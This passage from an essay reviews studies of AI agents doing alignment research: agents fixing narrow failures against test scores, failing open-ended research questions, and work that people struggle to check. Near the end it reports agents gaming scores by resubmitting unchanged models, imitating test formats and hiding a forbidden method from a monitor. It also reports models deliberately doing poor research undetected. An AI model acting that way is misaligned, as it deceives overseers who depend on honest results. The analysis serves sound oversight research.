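Even with several tests, a higher score did not always mean a safer model. On Petri's ten-point scale for deception, where lower is better, the original model scored 7.5. The agents' top-ranked method reduced this to 5.7 and a mid-ranked method reduced it to 5.4, a difference within the margin of error. Chen and colleagues checked only four methods for each of two failures, so it remains unclear whether further searching stops helping.

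They also acknowledge that the failures were narrow, that the tests are only proxies for how a model behaves in use, and that they did not check whether the fixes survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks. Developers do a lot of this training, so a fix that it erases would be of little use. An earlier version of the paper was called *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. The newer title limits the claim to well-understood failures.

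Agents may be able to do similar work on leading models. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours creating training data for an early version of the stronger Opus 4.8, and closed 65% of the safety gap, compared with 72% for the released model. But these figures cover only the ten failures the agent was trying to fix. Before the break-ins, Anthropic hadn't thought to test the model on that kind of cybersecurity exercise, so agents would have had no score to improve.

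### Two research papers without a score to follow

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, asked agents running the same model, Opus 4.8, to write conference papers answering the main questions from two unpublished papers. One question, from researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute and elsewhere, was about controlling the characters a language model can adopt. The other was about detecting when a model for tables starts receiving a different kind of data. The agents had six days, $3,000 for model use and additional computing power for experiments. The original authors then graded the results.

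Both papers failed clearly, scoring 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had nevertheless done all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired crashing machines and ran hundreds of experiments. In a survey Kirgis and colleagues ran beforehand, nine of the eleven collaborators who answered the question expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve.

The agents' first hypotheses resembled the original authors' early ideas, but the agents dropped them after small, weak tests. One had planned 42 hours of exploration and settled on an approach after five. The other tried a handful of signals for detecting changed data, found that none worked and concluded that none could. AI reviewers pointed out many of the faults that the human graders later found, and the agents responded mainly by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. Both agents finished with more than half their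 model budget unspent. This looks a lot like Wentworth's story of Carol, who turns from a hard problem to an easier one and finds a reason for switching.

GPT-5.6 Sol made similar mistakes on one of the questions, but it spent its entire $3,000 budget in just over two days. Kirgis and colleagues plan to repeat the test with newer models.

Two questions are a very small sample. The graders knew that AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approaches, and the agents had no option to report failure. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of their core team doubt that AI will soon improve itself into a runaway superintelligence. Still, the graders objected to basic choices of data and to conclusions that didn't follow from the evidence, and bias doesn't easily explain those objections. The two experiments used different tools and instructions, but the most obvious difference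 is that Chen and colleagues' agents had a trustworthy score to improve.

### What agents do to the value of expertise

One reading is that agents make ordinary machine learning labour less scarce and judgement more valuable. Suppose a project takes a specialist ten weeks: eight of coding and experiments, and two of choosing the question and interpreting the results. If agents take over the eight weeks and the specialist spends c weeks checking their work, she can complete this many times as many projects:

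10 / (2 + c)

If the agents' code needs no checking, the researcher completes five times as many projects. If she spends three weeks checking the code for each project, she completes twice as many, and if she spends eight weeks, the gain disappears. When no checking is needed, a newcomer who could only have done the coding would add little. One with enough research taste to take over the remaining two weeks of work on each project would add far more than before agents did the coding.

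Agents might instead help newcomers acquire this judgement faster. Chen and colleagues' agents tried about 150 methods for each failure, and described each one before training. A newcomer could predict the scores from these descriptions and check them against the results, which would give her quick feedback like a mentor's. But she would mainly learn what raises a score. Learning whether the score matters would take much longer, because she would have to find out which fixes still work on later models.

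Agents could also make it harder for beginners to learn by taking over the routine experiments that now teach them. Neither study measured how people's judgement changes when they work with agents. Bowkis and colleagues suggest a related experiment, in which non-experts and agents work together on research problems solved too recently for the agents to know the answers. Researchers could then compare ways of dividing the work. They could also test the non-experts alone afterwards to see whether they had learned anything.

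The first reading seems more likely to be right for a crisis lasting months, because agents can already do much of the engineering, while the faster learning is still only plausible.

### Work that people can't easily check

Bowkis and colleagues object that agents would often work on tasks where people can't reliably recognise mistakes. They distinguish crisp tasks, which have clear standards of success, from fuzzy ones, which require judgement. Alignment involves many fuzzy tasks on which even experts' judgement is systematically flawed. Agents could produce convincing but wrong safety research on these tasks even without deliberate sabotage.

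Bowkis and colleagues give several reasons why agents' mistakes could be harder to catch than people's. Developers train agents partly on human approval, so the errors that remain tend to be ones that reviewers miss. Copies of one model are likely to share blind spots. The amount of work may also put reviewers under pressure to hurry. One person spending an hour on each of the 1,601 short papers from Anthropic's experiment would need about 40 working weeks to read them all.

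They expect that in the early stages of automation people will still make the most important judgements, such as what to measure and whether the evidence is good enough to trust a new model. Later, agents may also invent the measures, and a flaw in one would then affect all the research that relies on it.

Monitoring found Anthropic's agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, even though the tasks were well defined. In 26 of these, an agent resubmitted an unchanged model in the hope of a luckier score. In others, agents imitated a test's format or tried to hide a forbidden method from the monitor. Chen and colleagues did not report a method from any of these attempts as a success. But the monitor was also Opus 4.8, and the agents weren't trying very hard to avoid detection. In 2025, Anthropic found that models could deliberately do poor research without simple AI monitors noticing.

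This gives companies a reason to recruit people even if agents become much better researchers. A newcomer who independently repeats an agent's experiment may catch an error that another copy of the same model would miss. It is less clear how well newcomers could check fuzzy work. Bowkis and colleagues propose studying this by testing which methods help non-experts find mistakes in tasks that only experts can judge. Funders could run such a study now, with mainstream machine learning researchers as the non-experts.
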